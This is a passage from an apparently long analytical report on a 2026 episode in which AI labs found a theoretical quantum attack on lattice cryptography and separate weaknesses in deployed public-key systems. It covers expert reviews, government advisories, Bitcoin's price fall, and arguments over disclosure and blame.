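Several of CIRG's 21 members had received the results on 16 November, and Otto reports that the US government received drafts the same day. Two weeks is a short time for this kind of review, and referees at a mathematics journal can take a year over one paper. But to judge the danger to the public, the members only had to work out whether the attack came close to breaking a key in actual use, which is much easier than checking every proof.

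The group used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate how many operations it would take. The first version of an algorithm is often inefficient, and an estimate based on an inefficient version would have made the standards look safer than they are. The group also made assumptions that favored the attacker and considered the smallest keys the standards allow, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. Even then, it concluded that 2^1000 quantum operations would be "far below" the number required. This is a lower bound, and the group did not publish an estimate of the actual number.

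The number 2^1000 is about 10^301. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If each atom were a quantum computer that had performed 10^15 operations a second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10^17 seconds ago, together they would have performed about 4 × 10^112 operations. Reaching 10^301 would take more than 10^188 times as many.

The shared key that ML-KEM produces is 256 bits long, so an attacker who knew nothing about lattices could find it by trying at most 2^256 keys. Nobody could ever try that many, but even if each guess took a million operations, Anthropic's attack would take more than 2^720 times as many operations as guessing.

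The group called the scale of the attack "galactic", as Anthropic's own paper had. It added that the raw count of operations makes the attack look easier than it is, because a quantum operation takes far more resources to carry out than an ordinary one.

CIRG gave the figure in a footnote without showing the calculation or listing the assumptions, and AI models did part of the work, so readers have to take the estimate largely on trust. But the margin is so wide that an ordinary mistake would not matter. If the group had overestimated the computation required by a factor of a trillion, the lower bound would fall only from 2^1000 to about 2^960.

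### The machine it would need

Engineers measure the size of a quantum computer in qubits, not operations. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a long calculation needs "logical" qubits, each a group of physical qubits that together detect and correct their own errors. Cloudflare puts the typical ratio at about a thousand physical qubits per logical qubit on superconducting machines, whose qubits interact only with their neighbors. Machines built from neutral atoms can rearrange the atoms during a calculation, and Cloudflare cites one such design, by the startup Oratomic, that needs only three or four physical qubits per logical qubit.

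Most of this is still theoretical. The Quantum Insider's *Cloudflare Accelerates Quantum-Security Push as New Research Shrinks Timeline* (2026) reported in April that no one had yet shown that any system could scale to the size needed to break encryption.

A quantum computer that could break the older cryptography is at least imaginable. In March 2026 Google's quantum researchers estimated that fewer than 1,200 logical qubits could break the 256-bit elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin, according to Protos' *Cloudflare’s 2029 quantum sprint raises Bitcoin alarm bells*. On superconducting hardware that meant fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, down from an estimate of about 9 million in 2023. Microsoft researchers calculated in 2017 that an attack on a curve of this size would have to run roughly 10^11 (about 2^37) of the most demanding quantum operations.

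A machine that could do this would be a disaster for anyone still relying on elliptic curves, but it would be no use for Anthropic's attack. Even at a billion billion operations a second, 2^1000 operations would take more than 10^275 years. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) summarized the attacks as needing quantum computers that don't exist and "runtimes longer than the life of the galaxy". If CIRG's lower bound is anywhere near right, the runtimes would be enormously longer than that.

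Cloudflare published its assessment quickly. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* at 21:53 GMT on 30 November that Anthropic had still not published anything. Cloudflare's post is timed about three hours later, at 01:04 GMT. Either its cryptographers had seen the results beforehand, or they read them and wrote their assessment within those three hours. In the second case, they may well have relied on CIRG's estimate, and the two assessments would not be fully independent.

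Some people doubt that anyone will build even the smaller machine. In *Why 9 tech giants are turning a known quantum computing threat*, an attack on what he regards as scaremongering, Walsh (2026) writes that some experts believe the necessary hardware may never exist. If they are right, Shor's algorithm and Anthropic's will both remain theoretical.

### Agreement about today's keys

Other specialists who commented also saw no danger to keys in use. Nadim Kobeissi, creator of the encrypted chat program Cryptocat and the early reader of the result, called it "very significant", Constantin reports, and wrote that Claude seemed to have found it entirely through prompting. He added that it did not concern RSA and that the RSA rumor "was silly to begin with". Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT, a member of the review group, expected no threat to today's encryption. A US government source had told New Scientist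 that the work was theoretical.

Ryan, writing for Trail of Bits the next day, agreed that no practical attack existed. But he thought researchers should reassess the strength of keys in all three lattice standards, including FN-DSA, in light of the results.

Several of these people had reasons to hope for a reassuring answer. One of CIRG's members helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and most of the human traffic that reaches Cloudflare depends on ML-KEM. Kobeissi had no standard of his own to defend and was plainly impressed by the attack. Trail of Bits sells security advice and might have gained from frightened clients, but it told them to change nothing. Because their interests differed so much, bias is a poor explanation for their agreement.

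### Disagreement about the future

Experts disagreed more about what might come next, partly because "post-quantum" has two meanings. Engineers use it for a system that no quantum computer anyone could build would break, while theorists use it for a system where the resources needed for every quantum attack grow very quickly as the system gets larger.

Aaronson wrote on 30 November that some of the main post-quantum systems were "not really 'post-quantum' at all", using the theorist's meaning. He had not yet seen the paper and said he was assuming that the result was correct. He accepted that large constants made the attack impractical, but warned that constants "can be and very often are improved". He expected the field to fall back on generic, unstructured lattices and accept their larger keys.

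In the update that Tsai quotes, written after the paper came out, he called the algorithm's dependence on rank (the number of blocks) the "most important new piece of information".

ML-KEM and ML-DSA grow by adding blocks, and the computation the algorithm needs still rises exponentially with the number of blocks. So even by a theorist's definition, the algorithm does not show that these two systems become easy to break when scaled up as designed. Aaronson's first description much better fits a system with a single block that keeps growing.

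CIRG wrote that it was "reasonable to expect" improvements to the attack in the near future. It left open whether they would make the standards or any other practical system easier to break. The group did not explain why it expected improvements, but its members had already used AI models to optimize the attack, so they knew something about how much further it could be improved. Improvements to other quantum attacks also support the expectation. For example, Google's estimate of the number of physical qubits needed to break elliptic-curve cryptography is about a twentieth of the 2023 estimate.

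Improvements of that size would hardly affect the lattice standards. NIST intended ML-KEM-512 to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which it estimates takes about 2^143 ordinary operations. Cutting the work twentyfold lowers the exponent by a little over 4. Researchers would need nearly 200 such reductions to get from 2^1000 to 2^143, and an attack of that size would still be out of reach. A practical attack would require a new idea that cut the exponent to a small fraction of its present size. Mathematicians have had such ideas about other problems, including factoring. Neither CIRG nor Aaronson estimated the probability of one here, and it is hard to see what either could have based an estimate on.

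Anthropic was more definite. Otto reports that the company said it had tested the method and concluded that it could not become a real-world threat. It still described ML-KEM and ML-DSA as two of "the strongest public key algorithms available". But Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* (2026) also quotes Anthropic calling its results "a limited signal that weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future".

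These positions are consistent if Anthropic thinks that its own algorithm can't be developed into a threat but that somebody might exploit the structure in another way. But its claim that the method "could not" become a threat goes further than its evidence. One group's failure to extend an attack doesn't show that others would fail, and the outside cryptographers who had spent two weeks on the same papers would not rule out such a threat.

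Anthropic's high ranking of the two standards is easier to defend, because it compares them with the other available public-key algorithms, and a far smaller quantum computer could break the most common of those. Someone who trusts ML-KEM less than they did a month ago can still prefer it to elliptic-curve cryptography.

### NIST's assessment

NIST, which had chosen the standards, was slower to comment. It had made no statement when Ryan published his guide on 1 December, and he predicted that working out what the results meant for the standards would take "weeks or months". Two days later, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the research and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". If the government had passed NIST the drafts it received on 16 November, the agency had up to 17 days to assess them, and its announcement was less hasty than it looks.

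NIST was judging its own work, and withdrawing ML-KEM would have disrupted most of the web. But NIST removed HAWK, another lattice scheme, from consideration after a Claude model found the attack on it in July, according to Information Age. That decision was much less disruptive because nobody was using HAWK yet, so it is only modest evidence that NIST would act as promptly against a standard in wide use.

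Despite its confidence, NIST called it "both prudent and urgent" for the agency and other cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections, given how capable AI had become as a tool for analysis. Its assessment covered only the research that Anthropic had reported by then, not the other weaknesses that the two companies announced on 5 December.

The cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, an essay for Newsweek on 4 December. He wrote that there was no immediate threat, but that people could not safely dismiss the breakthrough. He had been urging preparation for quantum computers for months, so the papers reinforced a view he already held.

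### Advice to users of the standards

Ryan's advice to organizations already using ML-KEM, ML-DSA or FN-DSA was "Right now, do nothing." He argued that making a mistake while rushing to replace keys or change settings was a greater risk to their secrets than the new attack. For example, an administrator worried about the attack might switch off ML-KEM on a web server, even though the attack does not work against ML-KEM. Browsers would then fall back on an elliptic curve alone, and anyone recording the traffic could read it once a large enough quantum computer existed.

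For organizations that had not yet moved, Ryan advised watching for guidance from experts and standards bodies, while CIRG recommended continuing the transition. CIRG said that delay would prolong their reliance on systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. By the estimates above, the quantum attack would take about 2^37 operations and the new attack more than 2^1000.

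NIST told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" the move, beginning with high-risk and critical systems. On the same day, Cloudflare (2026) brought its own deadline for completing the move forward from 2029 to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research.

The advice to "do nothing" and the advice to "accelerate" can both be right for the same company. A website that already uses ML-KEM can leave its key exchange alone while it prepares to replace its RSA or elliptic-curve certificate. People who only visit websites have no settings to change, and Ryan told readers who don't research or deploy this kind of cryptography that they did not need to worry.

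CIRG also recommended choosing the highest security level each application can support. It did not explain why, but a higher level leaves more room for attacks to improve before anyone has to replace the system.

For key exchange, the extra security adds only 864 bytes to each connection, less than a small icon on a web page. The public key grows from 1,184 bytes in ML-KEM-768 to 1,568 in ML-KEM-1024, and the reply grows from 1,088 bytes to 1,568. Signatures are larger, taking up 2,420 bytes at ML-DSA's lowest level and 4,627 at its highest, and a browser may have to receive several of them before a page starts to load. A small device that checks signatures over a slow radio link might not manage the highest level, which is presumably why the group left room for judgment.

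The group also encouraged hybrids that combine methods with different mathematical foundations. For key exchange, NIST has already picked a backup, HQC, that could replace the elliptic curve in today's hybrids. HQC is built on error-correcting codes, the mathematics that lets a phone recover a message from a noisy signal. It sends several times as much data as ML-KEM, so running both would add noticeable traffic for a busy website.

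SLH-DSA, a signature system that NIST standardized in 2024 alongside the two lattice systems, relies on hash functions, so an advance against lattices would not affect it. Its smallest signatures, however, are 7,856 bytes, more than three times the size of ML-DSA's. That size is tolerable for a software update that a computer checks once a month, but a nuisance for a website that people visit thousands of times a minute.

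CIRG advised organizations, whatever they choose, to build systems in which they can quickly replace any one method. Ryan likewise suggested preparing to change the key size or algorithm in case the standards bodies eventually call for it. A browser maker can send out new cryptography in an ordinary update, but the manufacturer of an electricity meter meant to last 20 years has to plan for changes before the meter leaves the factory, because a method fixed in the chip can be changed only by replacing the device.

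The group's strongest recommendation was that NIST and other standards bodies give priority to standardizing more public-key systems, based on diverse designs, "even at some cost in efficiency". Three of the five methods NIST has selected in its post-quantum competition (ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FN-DSA) depend on structured lattices of the same general type, so one discovery could damage all three.

Aaronson had wanted the field to accept that drawback years earlier, and CIRG held a similar view of unstructured lattices. It regarded Anthropic's failure to find a better attack on them as "meaningful evidence" that they can resist quantum computers. But Aaronson expected cryptographers to move away from structured lattices, while CIRG wanted people to keep adopting them and have alternatives ready. CIRG's plan carries less immediate risk, because unstructured systems are not yet ready to replace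 ML-KEM across the internet and pausing adoption would leave many connections without post-quantum protection.

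## The December statements about other weaknesses

The cryptographers who reassured the public on 30 November and 1 December were judging four papers about lattices and could not vouch for anything Anthropic and OpenAI had not shown them. On Wednesday 2 December, the US government announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting cryptography in use. By the end of the week it was clear that these discoveries were not the lattice results.

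### Two American statements on the same day

The National Security Agency breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. On 2 December it advised the owners of national security systems, which include classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA (2026) wrote in its press release that "frontier SI companies" had told the government about new discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". (SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) It added that this, alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing, "presents a significant threat to cryptographic systems ...".

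That day the NSA also published a calmer statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The three agreed that companies had disclosed discoveries about cryptography in use, but in their current assessment, recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

The two messages are compatible, although *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that they confused people. The NSA used the words "significant threat" for the discoveries and quantum computing together, and it was writing mainly for people who keep secrets for decades. A threat to those secrets can be serious long before anyone can carry it out.

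The cryptographer Michele Mosca has put the reason in a simple inequality. Let s be the number of years a piece of information must stay secret, m the number of years its owner needs to replace the old cryptography, and t the number of years until an attacker can break it. The owner is in trouble if

s + m > t

because information sent just before the replacement will still be sensitive when the attack arrives. Suppose that a discovery shortens t from 35 years to 25 (all these figures are invented). A military network with s = 25 and m = 5 was safe before the discovery, since 30 is less than 35, but it is not safe afterwards. An online shop with s = 1 and m = 5 is safe either way. The discovery would be a significant threat to the network even though nobody could use it for another 25 years.

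However, the three agencies' reassurance is weaker than it sounds, because it rules out only a danger that is both "immediate and widespread". It leaves open a danger that is immediate for a handful of targets, or one that is widespread but years away. The agencies may have meant to rule out both of these, as the British prime minister's office apparently did. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reported that the office considered the danger neither imminent nor pervasive. But that is the newspaper's paraphrase, and the American wording rules out less.

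Some of the urgency had other causes. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, pointed to a deadline of 1 January under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved methods for national security systems. President Trump had also signed an executive order in June to speed up the nationwide transition. And the NSA was worried about devices that check a signature on their firmware before they start, because many have the signature method built into the hardware.

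But a reminder about a deadline would not normally mention secret discoveries. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Edoardo Persichetti, who researches mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, called the warning "quite rare" and said it had surprised him.

### Eight technology companies

Later on 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement strongly supporting the government's efforts to speed up the move to post-quantum standards, which they wanted to happen "as soon as possible". These companies run much of the world's cloud computing and make the most widely used phones and browsers, so they can make much of the change themselves.

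Their support is weaker evidence about the discoveries than the list of names suggests. All eight companies could have favored a faster move because of quantum computers alone, so they could have signed without seeing any new result. Most had already been working on the move for years.

At least one signatory outside the AI labs knew something. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote on X that "we were briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the post. Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. That covers nearly all the public-key cryptography that the new standards will replace, so his advice is useful for planning but does not identify a weak system. Anyone who followed it would skip the move from RSA to elliptic curves that Lemmer-Webber had suggested on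 29 November and go straight to post-quantum methods.

Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. According to Soghoian's summary in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Joyce saw the matter as a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. Joyce and Prince differed more in tone than in substance, because an organization can start a large project immediately without expecting an attack that week.

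### Britain's confirmation

On the evening of 2 December, a careful reader could still have thought that the NSA meant Anthropic's lattice papers, since they had come out two days earlier and ML-KEM was "currently in use". But CNSA 2.0 relies on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the NSA would have been unlikely to tell the military to adopt these methods quickly if the problem was that somebody had found them weak.

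The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms "currently in use" and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers. He added that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

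This was the first public confirmation that a second set of findings existed, and it came from a senior official speaking under his own name. The NCSC had not made the discovery independently but had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. It is unclear from Whitehouse's reported remarks whether British mathematicians checked the work or accepted the American judgment, though the NCSC belongs to GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, and had people who could check it. Whitehouse spoke of one discovery, while the Americans had written of several, so his word "valid" may not cover everything the companies reported.

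The NCSC advised urgent action on migration but did not announce an emergency. It directed organizations to its existing timelines, which, as first published in 2025, gave them until 2035 to finish. In its blog post *Cryptographic agility* (2026), the agency warned that cryptography was developing "more quickly than we are used to". Organizations that plan their migration around a fixed list of methods may therefore have to revise the list before they finish.

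### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced

On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They had found them "in recent months", while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. Both companies confirmed that the NSA's announcement referred to these discoveries.

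The word "separately" matters because two teams are less likely than one to be wrong. It also suggests that a third team with a strong model could succeed. Both conclusions are weaker if the companies found different weaknesses, which their statement allows. It is also hard to know how separate the work was, because a researcher who hears that a rival has made progress on a problem learns that it is worth attacking, even if nobody reveals the method.

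The companies said the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics" and "have always existed". Someone else may therefore have found them earlier and kept them secret. The companies did not say whether the affected cryptography protects key exchanges, which would put previously recorded encrypted traffic at risk, or only signatures.

They were more definite about the replacements. They wrote that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, because those standards rest on different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. This went further than NIST's own assurance of 3 December, which covered only the results that Anthropic had reported. Soghoian notes that NIST had also promised a new, more aggressive timetable for retiring the older methods. Its 2024 draft timetable would have let organizations keep using elliptic curves and the longer RSA keys until 2035.

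The assurance came from the people who found the weaknesses, and outsiders cannot check it. But it fits what the NSA and the eight companies recommended. If the findings had also exposed weaknesses in the new standards, the NSA would have been moving its most sensitive networks from one weak system to another.

The companies that had discovered the weaknesses also wrote that these had no connection with the lattice papers, which confirmed Whitehouse's account. By then nobody could reasonably treat the outside reviews of those papers as reviews of the new findings.

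The statement does not name any algorithms, and the companies said they would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of the discoveries. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government does not approve. Outsiders have used that list to infer which algorithms are affected, but nobody with knowledge of the findings has publicly confirmed their inferences.

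The companies did disclose one decision about their own systems, which was to move their switch to post-quantum methods from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. This is better evidence of how serious they thought the weaknesses were than an adjective such as "significant", because doing several years of engineering in less than seven months takes people away from other work. A company that thought the weaknesses would stay harmless for decades would have little reason to do it. A company that expected attacks by Christmas would probably want to finish sooner, although there is a limit to how fast anyone can replace cryptography safely. The decision is weaker evidence than a secret one would have been, because the companies also had to show the public that they took their own warning seriously.

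The companies described the findings as not "an immediate threat to the public". That should not count as a second opinion on the government's assessment of 2 December, because the three agencies reached that assessment "in consultation with these technology companies". All these official accounts go back to the same disclosures, which the companies made to the US government and the NCSC heard about from its American partner. These sources are still much better than those behind the rumor, since the people involved have names and official responsibilities, and the NSA has the mathematicians to test what it hears.

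### The report about RSA-2048

None of the official statements directly addressed the most popular form of the rumor, but the Financial Times did. According to a December article by Bloomingbit, a cryptocurrency news site, the newspaper reported that the companies' findings do not break RSA-2048. Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography*, links to the newspaper's article and judges that the RSA claims seem, for now, to have been overblown.

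This news report is the best public evidence on the point, but it describes secret work, and neither company gave the same assurance in its statement. The report is consistent with Prince's advice to assume that RSA was affected. He was telling people what to plan for, and organizations have to replace RSA anyway because a large quantum computer would break it. The work could still have some bearing on RSA even if it "does not break RSA-2048". The report is consistent with a theoretical improvement that left 2,048-bit keys far out of reach, and also with a finding about something else entirely.

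### Bitcoin's price

Bitcoin owners had more reason than most people to worry, because a forged signature can transfer a coin and no bank can reverse the payment. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the NSA's warning, but it had already been falling.

| Date | Price of one bitcoin |
|---|---|
| 4 November | About $82,000 |
| 2 December, before the fall | About $59,000 |
| 3 December | Low of $50,926 |
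| 5 December | Below $41,000 |
| 7 December | About $46,500 |

The first two prices are estimates. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) put the price early on 5 December at about half its 4 November level. Hedgeweek's *Bitcoin plunges 14% as US security warning raises encryption fears* reported a fall of up to 14% on 3 December, which implies a starting price of roughly $59,000. That day's low comes from Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026), and the price on 7 December comes from Tangermann.

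By these figures, bitcoin lost about $23,000 between 4 November and 2 December and another $18,000 or more in the three days after the NSA's warning. The warning cannot have caused the larger loss, which came before it. The encryption rumor, which began in mid-November, may have caused some of that loss, but Tangermann describes bitcoin as already weak when news of the warning arrived.

Fears about encryption probably explain much of the fall on 3 December. James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, said that fears about cryptographic security were driving that day's selling "in significant part". The price also dropped within a day of the warning, and other cryptocurrencies fell with it. Forced sales made the fall steeper. Many traders buy with borrowed money, and an exchange automatically sells their holdings if the price drops too far, which pushes the price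 down again. These forced sales totaled more than $2.2 billion across the cryptocurrency markets in 24 hours.

Interest rates were another cause. Scott (2026), in *Bitcoin Hits a Two-Year Low as the Fed Turns Hawkish Again*, names the US central bank alongside the NSA. A "hawkish" central bank leans towards higher interest rates, which make bonds and savings accounts more attractive than bitcoin, which pays no interest. Nobody can say exactly how much of the loss was due to each cause.

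Even the part that did come from encryption does not necessarily reflect a belief that anyone could steal coins that week. The bank Standard Chartered halved its forecast for 2027 to $100,000, still more than twice the price at the time, because it feared that bitcoin would be slow to upgrade. No one is in charge of bitcoin, so its users have to agree on new software, whereas a company can order its engineers to change a method.

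Bitcoin's lowest price in the table came early on Saturday 5 December, apparently before the companies' statement that day, and two days later the price was about 13% higher. Tangermann thought the statement had done little to stop the losses. The rise suggests it may have helped more than that, but prices often rebound after such a steep fall, so the statement may not have been the cause.

The price is no guide to what the companies found. Traders were reacting to the same few public sentences as everyone else.

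### How the rumors compare

By 7 December, the different versions of the November rumor had fared very differently.

| Claim in November | Borne out | Contradicted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labs hold cryptographic "bombshells" | Both companies had unpublished findings about cryptography in use | Nothing so far | How powerful the findings are |
| A lab can factor large numbers in polynomial time on an ordinary computer | Nothing so far | Nothing directly | The whole claim |
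| A lab has cracked RSA-2048 | Only that labs were keeping something back | The Financial Times report | Whether the findings concern RSA in some lesser way |
| The labs can break public-key cryptography in general | Some of the cryptography in use has weaknesses | The post-quantum standards are unaffected | Which older methods have them |
| Anthropic has broken ML-KEM | It has a theoretical quantum attack on related lattice problems | The attack is useless against today's keys | Whether later attacks will do better |
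| A lab has proved that P = NP | Nothing so far | The announced findings cannot be such a proof | Nothing that the December statements bear on |

The last row follows because a proof that P = NP would imply polynomial-time attacks on all public-key cryptography, including the post-quantum standards, and the companies wrote that their findings do not affect those standards.

The factoring claim is the hardest to judge. The Financial Times report is about one key size, and a method could run in polynomial time and still be too slow to break keys of that size. So the report counts strongly against Bruckhoff's post on X but only weakly against the more technical rumor that came before it. There is still no public evidence for either.

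In its simplest form, the rumor was that an AI company had secretly broken the encryption that protects the internet. Most of this was closer to the truth than skeptics supposed in November. Two companies had findings that they had kept from the public, and they said the findings concerned "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". It is doubtful that anything was "broken", because the companies wrote of "weaknesses", which could mean anything from a modest theoretical speed-up to an attack that a rich government might soon afford. Rhein-Zeitung's headline that the rumors had been refuted was out of date within about two days.

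It is also unclear whether these findings started the rumor. A garbled leak of the lattice results would fit the timing. But the companies found the other weaknesses "in recent months", and America 2.0 had traced speculation about broken encryption back to October. Somebody could have heard about the secret findings and named RSA because it was the most familiar. Testing that explanation would require knowing when the companies made their discoveries and whom they told, and they have withheld the exact dates.

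## The dispute over disclosure and blame

Many of the people who assigned blame for the November alarm did so on 30 November and 1 December, when Anthropic had just published the lattice papers and few people outside the labs and the government knew about a second set of findings. Pearl (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way*, on the technology site Gizmodo, that the papers had dispelled the weekend's apocalyptic rumors. Because the alarm now seemed baseless, people looked for someone to blame.

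### The complaints about Aaronson

Recht accused AI companies, "cryptocurrency peddlers" and theoretical computer scientists of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that Aaronson's sentence about "bombshells" started a whisper campaign, which The Guardian and then Musk made worse. But he also wrote that the rumors began after Anthropic employees presented the lattice results at a conference at MIT on 16 November, nine days before Aaronson's post. The second explanation fits the dates better. It also supports Andrew Curran's report of a workshop there, although Recht does not say how he knew about the conference and may have learned of it from Curran.

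A writer for Alphaville, the Financial Times's commentary section on markets, called Aaronson's text "a very annoying blog post". One man demanded that the University of Texas fire Aaronson for spreading the idea that an ordinary computer could threaten cryptography, because he claimed only a quantum computer could. Aaronson found that this critic was an investor in D-Wave, which makes quantum computers. The critic was also wrong about the mathematics, since nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor large numbers quickly.

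Aaronson replied on 30 November that his only crime was that he "refused to lie" when readers asked him directly. He wrote that he had answered questions as openly as he could for 21 years of blogging, and that he had distinguished the result he was almost sure about from the rumors he could not assess.

This defense works better for Aaronson's answers to readers than for his widely quoted sentence about bombshells, which appeared in his own post. Pearl cites a blog comment in which Aaronson wrote that he had "heard many, many rumors" about the labs, which fits his account of answering questions. He could also have declined to answer without lying. But because he answers nearly everything, readers would have drawn their own conclusions from a sudden refusal, and they might have imagined something worse.

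A better complaint concerns the two days between Aaronson's posts. On 27 November he wrote that the breakthrough he knew about would not endanger any system in use. If he had written that on 25 November, editors would have found it harder to justify their headlines. But he may not have known it yet, since he said at the time that he was unsure what the labs had.

The joint announcement of 5 December helped his case because it confirmed that the labs had findings about cryptography in use. Critics who thought he had made a scare out of one harmless theorem were wrong about what the companies had found. But he had no firm grounds for the rumors of dangerous breaks when he passed them on.

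The security writer Bruce Schneier responded to the same rumors more calmly in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026). Writing a few hours before the papers came out, he said that he "annoyingly" had no inside knowledge. He warned that a result can shock cryptographers without breaking the encryption on any real traffic. He also expected lattices to be easier targets than RSA, because researchers have studied factoring for much longer. The lattice papers confirmed both points. But Schneier had an easier task than Aaronson because he had nothing to keep secret.

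### The press and the charge of a publicity stunt

In *Quantum Computing Encryption Circle Jerk*, Bode (2026) blamed "credulous" news stories and linked to examples from The Guardian, The Independent and the Financial Times. Another part of the Financial Times had scolded Aaronson for the same alarm that Bode accused the paper of helping to spread.

Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, put most of the blame on the labs. He wrote that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic publish "ominous, vague statements" about security threats, knowing how much damage these statements do. He compared the episode to a bomb threat followed by an admission that there was no bomb. Security staff had to drop other work to investigate the claims and answer journalists, partners and customers.

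The rumor took time away from other work, though Walsh does not estimate how much. Coinbase wrote a blog post about it, and Germany's cybersecurity agency assigned cryptographers to it. Some of the work was useful, since a company that listed its keys in November had a head start on the move that the NSA called for in December, but the hours staff spent reassuring customers did not help with that move.

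Walsh also argues that investors gain when markets believe AI companies have impossible abilities. Novaknown's *Anthropic Didn't Crack Encryption. The NSA's 'Immediately' Rests on a Secret* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% on 30 November, before the papers came out, partly because of the encryption rumors. Anthropic's shareholders therefore probably profited from a false impression.

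That does not show that Anthropic planned it. Its engineer Steve Weis had tried to correct the impression that his link was a hint, and the company said when it published that the results had no practical consequences. A company running a scare campaign would have been unlikely to do either. Walsh does not quote any of the posts he objects to, so readers cannot judge whether the people who wrote them meant to cause alarm.

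Walsh's comparison with an empty bomb threat no longer held four days after he wrote it. He was right about the lattice papers, but the two companies also knew of weaknesses in cryptography that people were using. If anything, this makes vague posts harder to excuse. An employee who hinted at a harmless theorem wasted other people's time, but one who hinted at a secret weakness would have told criminals and foreign governments that there was something to find before the US government was ready to warn anyone.

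Walsh wants journalists to demand technical evidence before they frighten the public. By that standard, they could not have reported the December findings, because nobody has published technical evidence for them. A lower standard, such as requiring a named official who has been told about the discovery, would have let them report the December warnings but not the RSA-2048 story.

Even people who took the rumors seriously disliked how the news came out. Zvi conceded that the communication had been poor and noted that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had criticized it on 2 December.

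### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers have a standard procedure, known as coordinated or responsible disclosure, for telling those who can fix a dangerous flaw before telling the public. Typically, a researcher reports a bug privately to the company that makes the program, and they agree on a publication date, often about 90 days away. Without a deadline, the company would have little reason to hurry. The company writes a fix and sends it to its users. The researcher then publishes the details so that others can check the work and avoid the same mistake.

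Announcing a flaw while hiding the details is risky even when a repair exists. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The makers of the affected software secretly prepared repairs and released them together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate in public for about a month, to give administrators time to install the repairs. Another researcher guessed the flaw, and the details were public after 13 days.

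Disclosing a flaw privately before announcing it works poorly for a mathematical weakness in an encryption method, because everyone who uses the method has to replace it and nobody can warn them all in private. Private warnings can reach only the organizations whose changes protect many others, such as browser makers, cloud companies and standards bodies. The rest of the repair depends on a public warning, because most users will not start replacing the method until they hear it.

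### The two weeks before the lattice papers

Anthropic followed the usual order of disclosure with its lattice results, giving them to outside cryptographers and the US government two weeks before the public. Recht thought there was "absolutely no need to embargo these results". He wrote that Anthropic could have posted them online and bragged about them, and nothing would have happened. Aaronson, who was milder, did not understand why Anthropic hadn't released the paper once rumors began, since the attack posed no imminent threat.

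In hindsight, publishing early would not have endangered anyone's keys. This was less obvious on 16 November, when the outside cryptographers had not yet estimated how far they could improve the attack. ML-KEM protects most browser traffic, so it was reasonable to spend two weeks finding out. If Anthropic had published immediately, the public would also have had only the company's word that the attack was impractical.

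These are good reasons for holding back the papers, but not for saying nothing after 25 November. Anthropic could have announced that it had a theoretical result about lattices, that the result did not concern RSA, and that outside experts were reviewing it. This would have given the press something to report besides the rumor, with almost no help to an attacker.

The joint statement suggests a possible reason for the silence, though this is only a guess. The companies had found the other weaknesses "in recent months", so Anthropic very probably knew about some of them by 25 November. If it had described the lattice result as harmless, reporters would have asked whether it had found anything else. It could not honestly have said no, and saying yes would have revealed a discovery it was still discussing with the government.

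The secret was also poorly kept. Coordinated disclosure requires those who know to stay quiet, and Recht complained that the audience at MIT had included "cryptocurrency swindlers". According to Zvi, Charles Hoskinson said he had been briefed on the paper when he posted his easily guessed hash of its title. Anthropic then had the disadvantages of both secrecy and disclosure, because people knew a result existed but could not read the part that would have calmed them.

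### Warning people without naming the weakness

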